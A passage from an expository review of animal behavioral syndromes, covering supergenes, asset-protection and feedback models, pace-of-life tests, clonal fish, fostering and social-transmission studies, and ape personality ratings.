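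The experiment did not test parental care, for which the evidence is still only correlational. *ESR1* may still link the two behaviors through pleiotropy, by acting in opposite directions in different parts of the brain. A second gene in the block, *VIP*, shows a similar pattern. It is more active in white-striped birds in an area associated with aggression, and more active in tan-striped males in an area associated with parenting. If both genes affect behavior, the sparrow's types result from both pleiotropy and linkage disequilibrium.

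### The t haplotype in house mice

The t haplotype is a block of four inversions that covers about a third of a mouse chromosome. It spreads partly because males with one copy pass it to more than half of their offspring. In a wild population near Zürich, females with one copy also lived longer than those without. In *A Selfish Genetic Element Influencing Longevity Correlates with Reactive Behavioural Traits*, Auclair, König and Lindholm (2013) expected these females to have a reactive style, because a long-lived animal has more to lose by taking risks.

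Auclair and colleagues tested 82 laboratory-raised descendants of mice from the same population, each twice. They measured boldness by counting visits to a cage with bedding that a cat had used. Females with the haplotype were less active, and their visits to the parts of a maze increased less from the first trial to the second, which the researchers interpret as slower formation of a routine. These females also tended to eat less. But they were no shyer and explored no less than other females, so they showed only part of the predicted style.

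Boldness and activity did correlate in females, at 0.47. The haplotype is unlikely to be the cause, because it had no detectable effect on boldness and the correlation was 0.62 among females without it. Those females all had the same version of the block, so something else must have linked the two behaviors in them. A large block of genes can therefore affect one trait in a syndrome without causing the traits to correlate.

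### How much shared physiology explains

Shared physiology explains the ruff and sparrow types much better than it explains ordinary syndromes. If a hormone or metabolic rate is the only link between two behaviors, the correlation between them is the product of their correlations with it. Two behaviors that each correlate at 0.26 with metabolic rate would correlate at only 0.07 with each other, about a third of the average of 0.198 in the 2012 meta-analysis. Measurement error hides part of the effect. If the repeatability of metabolic rate were 0.5, correcting for the error would raise the 0.07 to about 0.13.

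Metabolic rate could therefore account for much of the link between boldness and dominance, because both correlate with it. It cannot account for the average correlation of 0.345 between activity and exploration of new places, because neither behavior varies consistently with metabolic rate. Glucocorticoids are no better an explanation, since the 2023 review found no consistent relationship between them and most traits. Several hormones together might produce a substantial correlation, but only if most of their effects were in the same direction.

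A supergene avoids this problem because each animal inherits a whole set of differences together. Ruffs and sparrows also have only a few common versions of the supergene, so the birds fall into distinct types. Most boldness and aggression scores instead vary continuously, as they would if many genes and experiences each had a small effect.

The same mechanisms may still contribute to ordinary variation. Even among sparrows of one type, birds with more *ESR1* activity in the nucleus taeniae sang more at intruders, and birds with more in the preoptic area fed their nestlings more often. This could create a syndrome within a type only if birds with high activity in one area also had low activity in the other. Measuring both areas and both behaviors in the same birds would show whether they do.

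## Models in which an animal's condition links its behaviors

Two behaviors can also be correlated when no hormone or gene acts directly on both. If an animal's state, such as its size or expected number of future offspring, matters both in a fight and near a predator, animals that differ in that state should behave differently in both situations.

### Animals with more to lose

The simplest version of this idea is asset protection, which C. W. Clark described in 1994. An animal that can expect many more offspring loses more by dying, so it should take fewer risks.

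Let V be the number of offspring an animal can still expect. Suppose a risky act brings a gain g, also counted in offspring, but kills the animal with probability m. The average cost is mV, so the risk is worth taking when:

g > mV

The table applies this rule to two animals, one with V = 4 and one with V = 10.

| Situation | Gain | Risk of death | Animal with V = 4 | Animal with V = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
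| Fight | 0.3 | 0.05 | Accepts (cost 0.2) | Refuses (cost 0.5) |
| Risky meal | 0.3 | 0.05 | Accepts (cost 0.2) | Refuses (cost 0.5) |
| Larger risky meal | 0.6 | 0.05 | Accepts (cost 0.2) | Accepts (cost 0.5) |
| More dangerous fight | 0.3 | 0.10 | Refuses (cost 0.4) | Refuses (cost 1.0) |

In a population with both kinds of animal, the first two situations would produce a perfect correlation between boldness and aggression, even though the two traits share no genes. The last two would not add to a syndrome, because both kinds of animal make the same choice. Asset protection therefore predicts a correlation only where the stakes are high enough to deter some animals but not others.

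In *Life-history trade-offs favour the evolution of animal personalities*, Wolf, van Doorn and colleagues (2007) used this principle to explain why boldness, aggression and exploration often go together. They first had to explain why animals in one population would have different prospects. In their model, set out in full in Wolf's *Adaptive Individual Differences* (2009), animals live for two years and can breed at the end of each. Exploring thoroughly makes an animal more likely to find good food for the second year but less likely to breed in the first.

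In one model, some animals explore thoroughly and breed only in the second year, while others explore superficially and breed in both years. Each kind of food becomes less valuable as more animals use it, so neither strategy can take over the population. Once the numbers following each strategy have settled, thorough explorers average one offspring in the second year and superficial explorers average half that.

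Between the breeding seasons, the simulated animals could feed near a predator or fight over a resource. A separate gene controlled each choice, so any combination of boldness and aggression could evolve. The animals received the gain from feeding only if they survived, which makes the condition slightly stricter:

g > mV / (1 − m)

The meal added 0.1 offspring and carried a 10% risk of death. It was worth the risk only if it added more than 0.056 offspring for a superficial explorer, or more than 0.111 for a thorough one. Only the superficial explorers evolved to take it, and they also became the more aggressive fighters.

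In this version each animal had a single parent, so successful combinations of genes stayed together. Wolf's team also simulated sexual reproduction, with many unlinked genes of small effect. These genes determined how thoroughly an animal explored and how it adjusted its boldness and aggression to its exploration. The three behaviors now varied continuously. Across ten simulations, the correlation between boldness and aggression averaged 0.65 and ranged from 0.40 to 0.81.

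The sexual version of the model makes breeding experiments harder to interpret. Genes for exploration affect boldness and aggression indirectly, by changing how much an animal has to lose. A study of half-siblings would therefore find a genetic correlation, even though animals with the same prospects would not need to be equally bold or aggressive. To detect asset protection, a researcher would have to change the animals' prospects and see whether both behaviors changed.

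### Objections to the model

McElreath, Luttbeg and colleagues (2007), in *Evolution of animal personalities*, objected that asset protection should make animals more alike over time, because bold animals that survive their risks gain assets to protect, while cautious animals gain few.

The first two rows of the table show how this could happen. Suppose each gain of 0.3 adds to an animal's expected future offspring. Under the stricter condition, the animal should stop taking these risks once V exceeds 5.7. An animal that starts at 4 passes that point after six successful risks, and 74% of such animals would survive all six. The survivors then refuse these risks, as the animal that started at 10 does.

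McElreath and colleagues accepted that the difference could last if animals died before gaining much, or if an early decision mattered far more than later risks. They also found that the prospect of a valuable fight could make every animal avoid a risky meal beforehand so that it survived until the fight. The animals would then no longer differ in boldness, but they would still differ in aggression.

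Wolf's team replied that only gains saved for the future count as assets. An animal that immediately turns extra food into offspring has no more to lose than before. Long-lived animals may also repeatedly make decisions such as how thoroughly to explore, which can rebuild the differences. The team agreed that some animals become cautious as their prospects improve. Hover wasps, for example, stop taking risks when close to becoming the breeder in their group.

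The reply shows that convergence is not inevitable, but the 2007 model added the gains from risk to second-year reproduction. The model's detailed results covered only one or two risky choices per animal, although Wolf's team reported the same pattern with more choices. The model therefore explains more convincingly how a syndrome could arise than how it could last through a long life.

Massol and Crochet raised a second objection, about how the two exploration strategies originated. They agreed that a population with both strategies would be stable, but argued that a uniform population might never evolve to have both. If thorough exploration greatly reduces first-year breeding, small mutations can leave the population stuck with a single strategy. Wolf reprints the objection with the reply.

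Wolf's team ran more than 1,000 further simulations, varying this cost and the starting strategy, and both types appeared every time, so the outcome does not depend on the exact cost of exploring. It may depend on occasional large mutations, however. Mutations in these runs had a standard deviation of 0.3 on an exploration scale from 0 to 1, which meant some animals could jump straight to a very different strategy.

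Chan and Kim (2014), in *An Age-Structured Approach to Modelling Behavioural Variation Maintained by Life-History Trade-Offs*, also found that bold and shy animals could coexist. In their model, animals compete most with others of similar boldness, so an uncommon type has an advantage. But Chan and Kim assumed that bold animals were aggressive and explored superficially, so their result supports the idea that the types can coexist but doesn't explain how the syndrome arose.

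### Feedback between state and behavior

McElreath's objection involves negative feedback, in which a difference in state leads to behavior that reduces the difference. In positive feedback, the behavior increases the difference. A 2015 review by Sih and colleagues treated positive feedback as a central explanation for lasting differences between individuals.

Suppose two animals differ in state by an amount d. Let a be the effect of state on behavior, and b the effect of that behavior on later state. After one round, the difference becomes:

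d′ = (1 + ab)d

Over seven rounds, the difference nearly doubles if ab is 0.1 and falls by more than half if ab is −0.1. Positive feedback can therefore make a small difference, such as one from a lucky first meal, grow large before a limit such as maximum body size stops the growth.

An animal in good condition may escape predators easily, feed in the open and so stay in good condition, which is positive feedback. The feedback is negative if a hungry animal takes a risk, eats and then becomes cautious again. Laskowski and colleagues explain that parasites could cause either kind. An active animal may pick up more parasites. If the infection drains its energy, the animal will move less, but if the infection shortens its life, the animal may do best to become even more active and breed quickly.

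The direction of the syndrome also depends on how the state affects the animal. Under asset protection, thorough explorers are shy because they have more to lose. But McElreath and colleagues point out that thorough exploration might make animals larger or better informed, and so better at escaping predators and winning fights. Thorough explorers would then be bold and aggressive. Because state-based models can explain either pattern, a researcher has to specify in advance which state matters and how it affects the danger an animal faces.

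Most experiments that alter an animal's state suggest negative feedback, according to Laskowski and colleagues. They cite a 2021 meta-analysis in which poorly fed animals took more risks. If those risks bring in food, the animals should soon behave like better-fed ones. Belding's ground squirrels also explored and moved less when they were in better condition. Geckos raised on a restricted diet instead took fewer risks, but this effect faded with age.

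A correlation between state and behavior does not show that there is feedback between them. In red knots, a wading bird, gizzard size correlated with exploration, but experimentally changing the gizzard did not change how much the birds explored. Another experiment on red knots found positive feedback between gizzard size and foraging effort, but this feedback explained little of the difference between individuals.

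### How boldness can restrict other behavior

One lasting difference in behavior can also create others by limiting what an animal can do. Dubois and Giraldeau (2014), in *How the cascading effects of a single behavioral trait can generate personality*, simulated animals looking for food on a grid of 144 squares beside a refuge. In the main runs, 10 of the 20 animals were shy and accepted a danger of up to 0.1, and the other 10 were bold and accepted up to 0.9. Each animal either searched for its own food or looked for food that another had found, depending on which tactic had worked better for it.

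When the whole area was fairly safe, boldness did not correlate with the number of neighbors an animal had. When danger rose steeply with distance from the refuge, the shy animals crowded into the safer squares and so appeared more sociable. This happened even when neighbors gave no protection, so the animals were crowding together because they avoided the same dangerous places, not for safety in numbers.

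Boldness then also correlated with how the animals found food, but the direction depended on how far they could see. If they could see only adjacent squares, shy animals used others' finds more often because they had more neighbors. If they could see the whole area, bold animals used others' finds more often because they were willing to go wherever the food was.

This mechanism could explain why some syndromes appear only where predators are common, without any difference in genes. It differs from asset protection because boldness only limits where the animal can use each foraging tactic and does not change the value of either one.

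The simulation did not include aggression, so it does not directly explain the stickleback syndrome. The correlation with sociability also exists only while shy animals remain crowded near cover. If a researcher moved each animal to an identical tank and tested it alone, the correlation would disappear unless crowding had changed the animals in some lasting way. The cascade therefore explains behavior in free-living groups better than it explains correlations in laboratory tests. It also does not explain why some animals are bolder than others.

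### What the models require

These models all require a lasting feature of the individual and consequences that depend on that feature. In asset protection, an animal's expected number of future offspring persists and determines how much it loses by dying. In a feedback model, the animal's behavior can maintain a state that would otherwise change. In the cascade simulation, a fixed tolerance for danger determines which places an animal can use.

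The persistent feature doesn't have to be inherited or part of the body. Wolf's team expected syndromes to arise from differences in social rank, or between animals with and without a territory. These differences would have to last, because a rank that changed every day could link boldness and aggression only within individuals.

To learn why state and behavior are linked, researchers can measure both repeatedly in the same animals. According to *Recent models for adaptive personality differences*, a correlation within individuals would suggest that animals adjust their behavior as their state changes. If only the individuals' averages correlate, the link may be inherited.

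### Testing the pace-of-life hypothesis

The pace-of-life hypothesis applies the trade-off between present and future reproduction to many traits at once. Biologists first used it to compare species and populations, and in 2010 Réale and colleagues extended it to individuals within a population. It predicts that some animals grow fast, breed early, take risks and die young, while others grow slowly, avoid danger and live longer.

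The overall evidence is weak. In 2018 Royauté and colleagues meta-analyzed 179 correlations between behavior and either life history or physiology, from 42 studies. They counted correlations in the predicted direction as positive, and the average was only 0.06 (interval −0.01 to 0.14). Growth rate had a stronger correlation with behavior, at 0.23, but in females the average correlation was −0.16, opposite to the prediction.

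Many of these studies did not properly test the hypothesis, which concerns lasting or inherited differences among individuals. Only about a third of the estimates used repeated measurements or genetic correlations. For *Individual differences in behaviour explain variation in survival*, Moiron, Laskowski and Niemelä therefore collected the original data from other researchers and calculated among-individual correlations, obtaining 125 estimates of the link between survival and boldness, activity, exploration, aggression or low docility.

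The hypothesis predicts a negative correlation between risky behavior and survival. The average correlation was 0.072 (interval −0.105 to 0.201), so risk-takers did not generally die sooner. In the wild they tended to live longer, with a correlation of 0.156 (interval 0.019 to 0.314). In the laboratory there was no clear relationship.

When Moiron and colleagues ignored the direction of the correlations, behavior explained about 4.4% of the variation in survival. Risky behavior may therefore shorten life in some cases and go with a longer life in others, so that the effects largely cancel out on average.

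Moiron and colleagues suggest that risk-takers in the wild may be in better condition. An animal that obtains plenty of food may be able to fight often and still live a long time. If animals differ more in how much food they obtain than in how they use it, risk-takers can outlive cautious animals even though every risk reduces their chance of survival. Differences in condition could therefore hide a trade-off between risk-taking and survival. This explanation is closer to positive feedback than to asset protection, in which animals with the least to lose are the boldest.

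The same problem appears in genetic studies. Laskowski and colleagues cite work on the cricket *Gryllus bimaculatus* in which crickets with genes for more exploration lived shorter lives, but those with genes for more aggression lived longer. A single axis from slow and cautious to fast and bold cannot account for both results.

The correlations may appear only in certain environments. Hämäläinen, Guenther and colleagues (2020), in *Environmental effects on the covariation among pace-of-life traits*, expected them mainly in harsh conditions, where taking risks should have real disadvantages. Four studies in their review found the correlations only in harsh conditions, but two found them only in favorable conditions and three found no effect of the environment. Young lemon sharks, for example, showed the predicted link between risk-taking and fast growth only in a population with few predators.

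*Ecological conditions drive pace-of-life syndromes* compared two populations of Eastern mosquitofish under the same laboratory conditions. The slower-growing population was bolder and more active on average, the opposite of what the pace-of-life hypothesis predicts. The traits were correlated among individuals in that population but not in the faster-growing one. They can therefore evolve separately, and the hypothesis cannot describe a set of correlated traits that every population shares.

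### How much an animal's state explains

Niemelä and Dingemanse tested state-based explanations more broadly in a 2018 meta-analysis. They found that bolder, more aggressive, more exploratory or more active animals tended to have higher metabolic rates, higher hormone levels and larger bodies. But such states accounted for only about 5% of the behavioral variation among individuals.

Like metabolic rate, a state this weak can link two behaviors only slightly. If it explains 5% of the variation in both boldness and aggression, it alone would produce a correlation of only about 0.05 between them. A correlation of 0.20 would require four unrelated states of that strength, all acting in the same direction.

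This is stronger evidence against body size, hormones or metabolism as a general explanation than against asset protection, because none of the three is a direct measure of how many offspring an animal can still expect. A large animal may have many breeding seasons ahead or be near the end of its life. Wolf, van Doorn and colleagues (2013), in *The Evolution of Animal Personalities*, also point out that animals of the same sex, age and size often differ consistently in several behaviors. Any state that causes those differences must be harder to observe, and even clones can come to differ.

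Laskowski and colleagues concluded in 2022 that both the pace-of-life hypothesis and feedback models had mixed support. The support for feedback models is mixed because experiments mostly found negative feedback, which should erase lasting differences between individuals. Positive feedback could still occur early in life, before researchers usually begin testing.

A field study also suggests that early life matters. In *Associations between metabolic rate and personality in a free-living small mammal*, Qiu, Schradin and colleagues (2025) tested 75 wild female bush Karoo rats. The more proactive rats had higher resting metabolic rates, as the pace-of-life hypothesis predicts. But when the researchers included life history and surroundings in the analysis, they traced the association to the rats' dates of birth.

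Rats born at different times of year may have grown up with different food or weather, which could have affected both their metabolism and their behavior. If so, changing an adult's metabolic rate might not change its behavior. Hämäläinen and colleagues found that harsh conditions affected pace-of-life correlations most consistently when animals experienced them early in life. *A development-centric perspective on pace-of-life syndromes* argues that this research should center on development.

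## Clones, foster parents and social learning

Biologists can test whether lasting differences between animals require genetic differences by studying genetically identical animals. The Amazon molly, a small freshwater fish, suits this work unusually well. All Amazon mollies are female and produce clones of themselves, although they need sperm from a related species to start the embryos' development. They give birth to live young and do not care for them, so researchers can isolate each fish on the day it is born.

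### Fish that are all clones

Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017), in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, raised newborn mollies from a single clone. The newborns' mothers were sisters from one brood. Some fish lived alone from birth, and others lived with three siblings for the first 7 or 28 days. When the fish were seven weeks old, the team placed each of the 94 alone in a bare round tank on four days and measured how far it swam in five minutes.

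Repeatability in the isolated fish was 0.35 (interval 0.13 to 0.52), although the researchers had expected these fish to behave alike. The average across published studies of all kinds of animals is similar, at 0.37. Repeatability was also 0.35 in fish that had spent a week with siblings, and 0.29 in those that had spent four weeks. Time with siblings had no detectable effect on repeatability, but the intervals are wide enough that the study could have missed a moderate one.

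The isolated fish still shared water with siblings. Each tank held four, separated by sponge walls that blocked sight and contact but let water through. The analysis did not separate the effect of the tank from the effect of the individual fish, so some of the 0.35 may reflect differences between tanks.

*The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish* (Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues, 2022) reports a later experiment on 26 newborn mollies, each kept in its own tank. A camera photographed each fish every three seconds during the day for ten weeks, producing more than 900,000 pictures per fish. On the first day of life, hour-to-hour repeatability was already 0.65 for swimming speed and 0.80 for distance from the walls.

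A fish's swimming speed in the first week predicted its speed in the tenth. High repeatability within one day does not prove that a difference will last, because a fish still upset by its move to the tank might swim slowly all day. The differences between fish widened with age, as they would if a fish's state and behavior reinforced each other, although body size and growth explained less than 1% of the variation.

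Each fish was always kept and filmed in its own tank, so a lasting peculiarity of the tank would look like a peculiarity of the fish. The 2017 experiment avoided this problem by testing every fish in the same arena. Together, the two experiments are strong evidence that genetically identical animals can have lasting differences in behavior.

In *Born This Way*, a larger experiment on how these differences begin, Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues (2026) filmed 107 cloned mollies from 13 mothers for their first four weeks. Half of the tanks received water from a tank holding a predatory fish that the researchers fed a molly twice a week. Mollies in this water swam more slowly and stayed closer to their refuge, but they differed from one another about as much as mollies in clean water.

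Repeatability started low in this experiment and rose with age. For speed, it stayed below 0.2 until after the third week, whereas the 2022 study had found high values from the start. Gallagher and colleagues think that using more mothers let them separate differences between mothers from differences between siblings. Differences between mothers accounted for 66% of the variation in speed, and differences between siblings for only 6%. The mothers were clones too, so their influence must have come from something other than genetic differences, perhaps hormones or nutrients in the egg. A mother's own speed did not predict that of her young.

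Siblings also tended to share a birth date, and the researchers adjusted for time of year using only four broad batches. Season may therefore explain part of the apparent effect of mothers, much as date of birth explained the link between metabolism and behavior in bush Karoo rats.

### Does a syndrome form among clones?

These experiments show that single behaviors can become repeatable without genetic differences, but they provide much less evidence about correlations between behaviors. The 2017 study measured only distance swum. In the 2022 study, speed correlated tightly with the share of time spent moving, variation in speed and distance from the walls. But speed, variation in speed and the share of time spent moving are nearly the same measurement, so these correlations are weak evidence that separate traits had become linked.

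Speed and refuge use in the 2026 experiment are a better pair. The pattern for refuge use was the reverse of the one for speed, since mothers accounted for 2% of the variation and differences between siblings for 27%. Gallagher and colleagues analyzed the two behaviors separately, but their figures limit how strong a syndrome could be. The largest raw correlation that lasting differences could produce is:

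√(0.66 × 0.02) + √(0.06 × 0.27) = 0.24

Even if mothers with fast young always had the young that used the refuge most, or always least, and the link among siblings were equally perfect, the correlation between the fish's lasting averages would be only about 0.53 in either direction. This is because differences between mothers account for most of the lasting variation in speed but less than half of that in refuge use. The limit is approximate, since the effect of mothers on speed could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 89%. It still suggests that cloned mollies differ in speed and in hiding mostly for different reasons.

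### Identical mice in a shared enclosure

Inbred laboratory mice are almost genetically identical, and they show a wider range of social behavior than an isolated fish can. In 2013 Julia Freund and colleagues reported on 40 such mice that lived together in one large enclosure with many things to explore. Antennas around the enclosure detected a chip in each mouse, and the team used the records to calculate its roaming entropy:

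RE = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln k

Here pᵢ is the share of time a mouse spends near antenna i, and k is the number of antennas. A mouse that never leaves one antenna scores 0, and one that splits its time equally among them all scores 1. The mice became less alike in roaming as they grew older. Those that roamed more widely also grew more new neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. According to *What Is Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Good for?*, roaming explained 20% of the differences in new neurons, a correlation of about 0.45. Either could partly cause the other.

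Bierbach and colleagues point out that mice living in a group may come to differ because of how they treat one another. For example, a mouse that loses an early fight might avoid part of the enclosure from then on. The mouse experiment therefore shows that individuality can arise without genetic differences, but not that it can arise without differences in social experience. The mollies developed individual differences even though they were kept in isolation.

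*Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice* describes a similar result in 38 females followed for 12 weeks. Some kept roaming widely, while others came to roam less. The researchers compared 15 of each and left out the eight whose roaming had increased or fallen only slightly, so the two groups are the ends of a range, not natural types.

Another team measured more behaviors in 18 identical mice sharing an enclosure called Souris City. *Social interactions impact on the dopaminergic system and drive individuality* reports that the mice developed distinct profiles, including how much time each spent alone and which compartments it used. Such profiles can be stable without forming a syndrome. For example, one mouse may stay active and solitary for months while another stays active and sociable. Eighteen animals are also too few to establish whether these behaviors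 form a syndrome, since a study of that size has at least an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.62 or stronger.

*Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment* found that a stimulating enclosure increased variability among genetically identical mice in only some traits. If one process drove all the differences, variability should have risen in every trait. This finding fits the molly results, in which speed and refuge use had different sources.

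### Foster parents

Researchers can use clones to study how behavior varies among genetically identical animals. In animals whose genes differ, they can use fostering to study how much upbringing matters, because the young did not inherit their genes from their foster parents.

In *Environmental transmission of a personality trait* (2013), Schuett, Dall and colleagues studied captive zebra finches raised by foster parents. They measured how the genetic and foster parents explored an unfamiliar environment before breeding, then tested the young once they had grown up. The foster parents' exploration predicted that of the young, but the genetic parents' exploration did not. In body size, the young followed their genetic parents, not their foster parents.

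The result for size shows that the experiment could detect strong inheritance, but the experiment could still have missed a weaker genetic influence on exploration. The finding on exploration also does not extend to all birds, since great tits responded quickly when researchers bred them to explore faster or slower.

An animal may resemble its foster parent without having learned from it. *Parental food provisioning is related to nestling stress response* describes an experiment in which researchers swapped some wild great tit nestlings between nests. The nest a bird grew up in strongly affected its response to handling at 14 days, a response that predicts later exploration. The researchers traced the effect to the weight of caterpillars the parents had brought, especially on day four. An exploratory zebra finch may likewise feed its young differently, and the young may become exploratory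 without copying the parent.

Parental care can have such effects in mammals too. In genetically uniform mice, *Natural variations in maternal behavior shape anxiety and hippocampal neurogenesis in offspring* found that ordinary differences in mothers' care correlated with their pups' behavior. The pups of less attentive mothers also varied more, perhaps because they left the nest more often and had more varied experiences.

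Schuett's experiment covered only exploration, but a fostering study has to measure at least two behaviors to show that upbringing transmits a syndrome. Winney, Schroeder and colleagues (2018), in *Heritability and social brood effects on personality*, measured three in wild house sparrows on Lundy, an island off southwest England where birds rarely arrive or leave. The researchers had moved many nestlings to other nests the day after hatching. They counted how many squares a nestling crossed in 30 seconds and how much an adult flew and hopped in a tent with artificial trees. To measure boldness, they taped white paper over the entrance hole of the nest box and timed how long a parent took to go in after first touching the box.

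Exploration and nestling activity were partly inherited, but the researchers did not detect inheritance of boldness. Nestlings raised in the same brood also had similar activity levels, whoever their genetic parents were. The three behaviors did not form a syndrome, so there was no cluster that genes or upbringing could pass on. However, the researchers measured activity in nestlings and exploration and boldness in adults, which makes a correlation harder to find than if they had measured all three at the same age.

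The Finnish blue tits described earlier had a syndrome linking aggression to low docility, but the nest they were raised in explained at most 16% of the variation in either trait. Even if the nests that raised the most aggressive birds always raised the least docile ones, nests could have contributed −0.16 at most to the raw correlation of −0.46.

Crowding can also alter one trait and leave another unchanged. In *Growing up in a crowd*, chicks of a colonial bird explored more if they grew up where few others were breeding, and conditions before hatching had a similar effect. Neither changed the chicks' anxiety score. The researchers calculated both scores by principal component analysis, which normally produces uncorrelated scores, so they could not have found a syndrome linking the two.

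### A baboon troop that stayed tolerant

Wild olive baboons in Kenya provide the strongest candidate for a socially transmitted cluster. Females stay in the troop where they were born, while males leave at adolescence and join another. *A Pacific Culture among Wild Baboons* (Sapolsky and Share, 2004) describes a troop that changed after a chance outbreak of disease.

In the early 1980s, about half of the males in Forest Troop went each morning to a tourist lodge's garbage pit, where they had to compete with another troop for food. They were more aggressive than the males that stayed away, although they ranked no higher on average. Between 1983 and 1986, tuberculosis from infected meat killed all of these males and no other member of Forest Troop. The surviving males were unusually unaggressive, and the troop now had more than twice as many females per male.

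By 1993, all the surviving males had gone and males born elsewhere had replaced them, but the troop's unusual behavior remained. Sapolsky and Share compared ten Forest Troop males from 1993 to 1996 with males from the same troop before the outbreak and with males from Talek Troop, about 50 kilometers away.

| Measure | Forest Troop in 1993–1996, compared with the other males |
|---|---|
| Overall rate of aggression | Similar |
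| Attacks on females | Fewer |
| Attacks by high-ranking males on much lower-ranking ones | Fewer |
| Grooming between males and females | More |
| Time the top male kept his position | Similar, about a year |
| Stress hormones in low-ranking males | Not raised, unlike before the outbreak |

The troop's males fought about as often as males in other troops, though popular accounts call the troop peaceful. They differed in whom they fought, mostly challenging males close to them in rank and seldom harassing animals that posed no threat.

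Several behaviors had therefore changed together and outlasted the males that began them. Genes are an unlikely explanation because the new males came from many surrounding troops. Newcomers attacked and displaced females as often as newcomers did elsewhere, which suggests that the troop was not simply attracting tolerant males. Sapolsky and Share also checked whether the surplus of females had made competition unnecessary. In five published studies of troops with at least two females per male, the baboons behaved like the comparison males.

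The resident females did treat newcomers differently. They groomed a new male sooner and sat near him more often, even if he had recently been aggressive. Sapolsky and Share therefore doubt that the troop used reward and punishment to teach males to behave well. They think it more likely that newcomers copied the resident males or became less aggressive because the females were relaxed around them.

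If the females' tolerance caused the rest, the troop passed on one habit with several consequences rather than several separately learned traits. The females may not have passed it on at all. They stay in one troop for life, so many that had lived through the outbreak were probably still there a decade later. Sapolsky and Share acknowledge that they cannot tell whether each part of the pattern spread in the same way, and they could follow only five newcomers in Forest Troop. Their statistical tests also counted the same male again each year, which makes the sample look larger than ten males from one troop.

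A difference between troops also does not establish a behavioral syndrome, which requires traits to be linked among individuals. Forest Troop's males groomed more and harassed less on average, but this does not show that the males who groomed most also harassed least. Farmed seabream were more active and more aggressive than wild ones, but the two traits were not linked among individuals.

Other evidence suggests that monkeys can acquire a social style from companions. Sapolsky and Share cite an experiment in which young rhesus monkeys lived with stumptail macaques, a more conciliatory species, and adopted the stumptails' way of making up after fights. *Integrating culture into primate conservation* reports that as many as six neighboring groups of vervet monkeys differ in several kinds of behavior. Social learning is a plausible cause because the groups belong to one genetic population and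 live in similar surroundings, but these differences, too, are between groups.

### Traditions that consist of one habit

The clearest evidence of social transmission in animals concerns much narrower behavior. In 2015 Lucy Aplin and colleagues reported an experiment on wild great tits near Oxford. They trained two birds from each of several local populations to open a puzzle box by sliding its door, to the left in some populations and to the right in others. Both directions gave access to the same food. After the trained birds returned to the wild, most other birds that learned to open the box slid the door the same way as the trained birds in their population, and the preference survived a large turnover in the population.

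Because the researchers chose the direction, neither genes nor local conditions can explain why the populations differed. The baboon study could not include this control. The birds learned how to open a door, but there is no evidence in the result that they also acquired the boldness or aggressiveness of the birds they learned from.

The same is true of most animal traditions. On the Japanese island of Koshima, a young macaque named Imo began dipping sweet potatoes in water before eating them. *In-Group Conformity Sustains Different Foraging Traditions in Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella)* reports that the habit spread first to her female relatives and then to other families, so slowly that some critics doubted the macaques were learning it by watching.

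Animals only sometimes adopt the local habit. *Conformity and individual preference shape nest material use in zebra finches* notes that wild vervets adopted the food preferences of groups they joined, whereas captive chimpanzees did not. Nine-spined sticklebacks switched to the feeding sites their companions preferred, while guppies kept their own. In *Wild parrots exhibit age-dependent conformity when learning about novel food*, Penndorf, Barrett and colleagues (2026) found that conformity depended on age.

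A few studies examine behavior closer to the traits in behavioral syndromes. *Genes, social transmission, but not maternal effects influence responses* concludes that both genes and social transmission affect how wild Japanese macaques respond to new objects and new foods. Biologists usually treat both responses as exploration, which is broader than a technique for opening a box, so this may be social transmission of one broad trait.

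The focus on habits may partly reflect what is easy to observe. *Peace Lessons from an Unlikely Source* notes that an observer can see at once whether people eat with chopsticks or a fork, but needs much longer to judge whether their society is egalitarian. The essay also describes how female macaques and baboons inherit their mothers' rank. A young female learns which opponents her mother and sisters will help her fight, and comes to dominate those opponents. When experimenters removed the relatives, dominant females lost their positions.

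Animals that inherit their mother's rank could also acquire a whole cluster of her traits without copying any of them. Rank can last for years, and the models in the previous section predict that a lasting difference in rank could link boldness to aggression. A daughter would then resemble her mother in both traits because her family had put her in the same social position. To test this, researchers would need to measure both traits in females whose rank had changed after they gained or lost supporters.

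The molly experiments are good evidence that lasting individuality does not require genetic differences. The evidence that animals socially transmit whole trait clusters is far weaker. It rests mainly on one baboon troop, and no fostering experiment described here shows that foster parents pass on a correlation between traits.

Such an experiment would resemble the half-sibling method for estimating genetic correlations. Researchers would repeatedly measure boldness and aggression in foster parents and in the young they raised, then test whether bolder foster parents raised more aggressive young. If the correlation between a foster parent's boldness and its foster young's aggression were 0.1, researchers would need about 780 foster families, with one young animal tested from each, to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

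## Ratings of apes and of people in different societies

Apes live too long and breed too slowly for most of the experiments that researchers use on fish and birds. Many primate researchers therefore ask keepers and others who know the animals to rate their personalities on a questionnaire. The questionnaire covers dozens of traits at once, but it also brings language into the data, because people score the animals on traits defined in words.

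Each item on the standard ape questionnaire pairs a trait name with a short description. *Personality links with lifespan in chimpanzees* gives the example of "Fearful", which describes an animal that reacts excessively to real or imagined threats by screaming, grimacing or running away. Several people score the animal on each item, and researchers average their scores.

Researchers then use factor analysis to find which scores go together. The method assumes that a few unobserved factors each influence many items, and an item's loading measures how strongly the item is related to a factor. If two items are linked only by one factor, their correlation is the product of their loadings, as with two behaviors linked only by a hormone. Loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 would therefore give a correlation of 0.56. A factor summarizes a set of correlations and need not have a single cause.

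### Factors in apes and macaques

Factor analysis of human personality questionnaires usually gives the "Big Five": extraversion (sociable and assertive), agreeableness (kind and cooperative), conscientiousness (organized and reliable), neuroticism (anxious and easily upset) and openness (curious and imaginative). King and Figueredo (1997), in *The Five-Factor Model plus Dominance in Chimpanzee Personality*, looked for a similar structure in 100 zoo chimpanzees rated on 43 adjectives. Agreement between raters was 0.75 overall, where 1 is perfect. The ratings formed six factors, five that resembled the Big Five and a sixth for dominance.

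The resemblance comes partly from the choice of questionnaire items. King took 41 of them from a list of human trait words, according to Alexander Weiss, who has worked on this questionnaire for decades. But nine items loaded most strongly on a different factor from the one they belong to in humans. "Lazy", for example, suggests irresponsibility in a person, but raters seem to have used it for chimpanzees that moved little.

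Later studies compared their factors with the original ones using Tucker's congruence coefficient:

φ = Σxᵢyᵢ / √(Σxᵢ² × Σyᵢ²)

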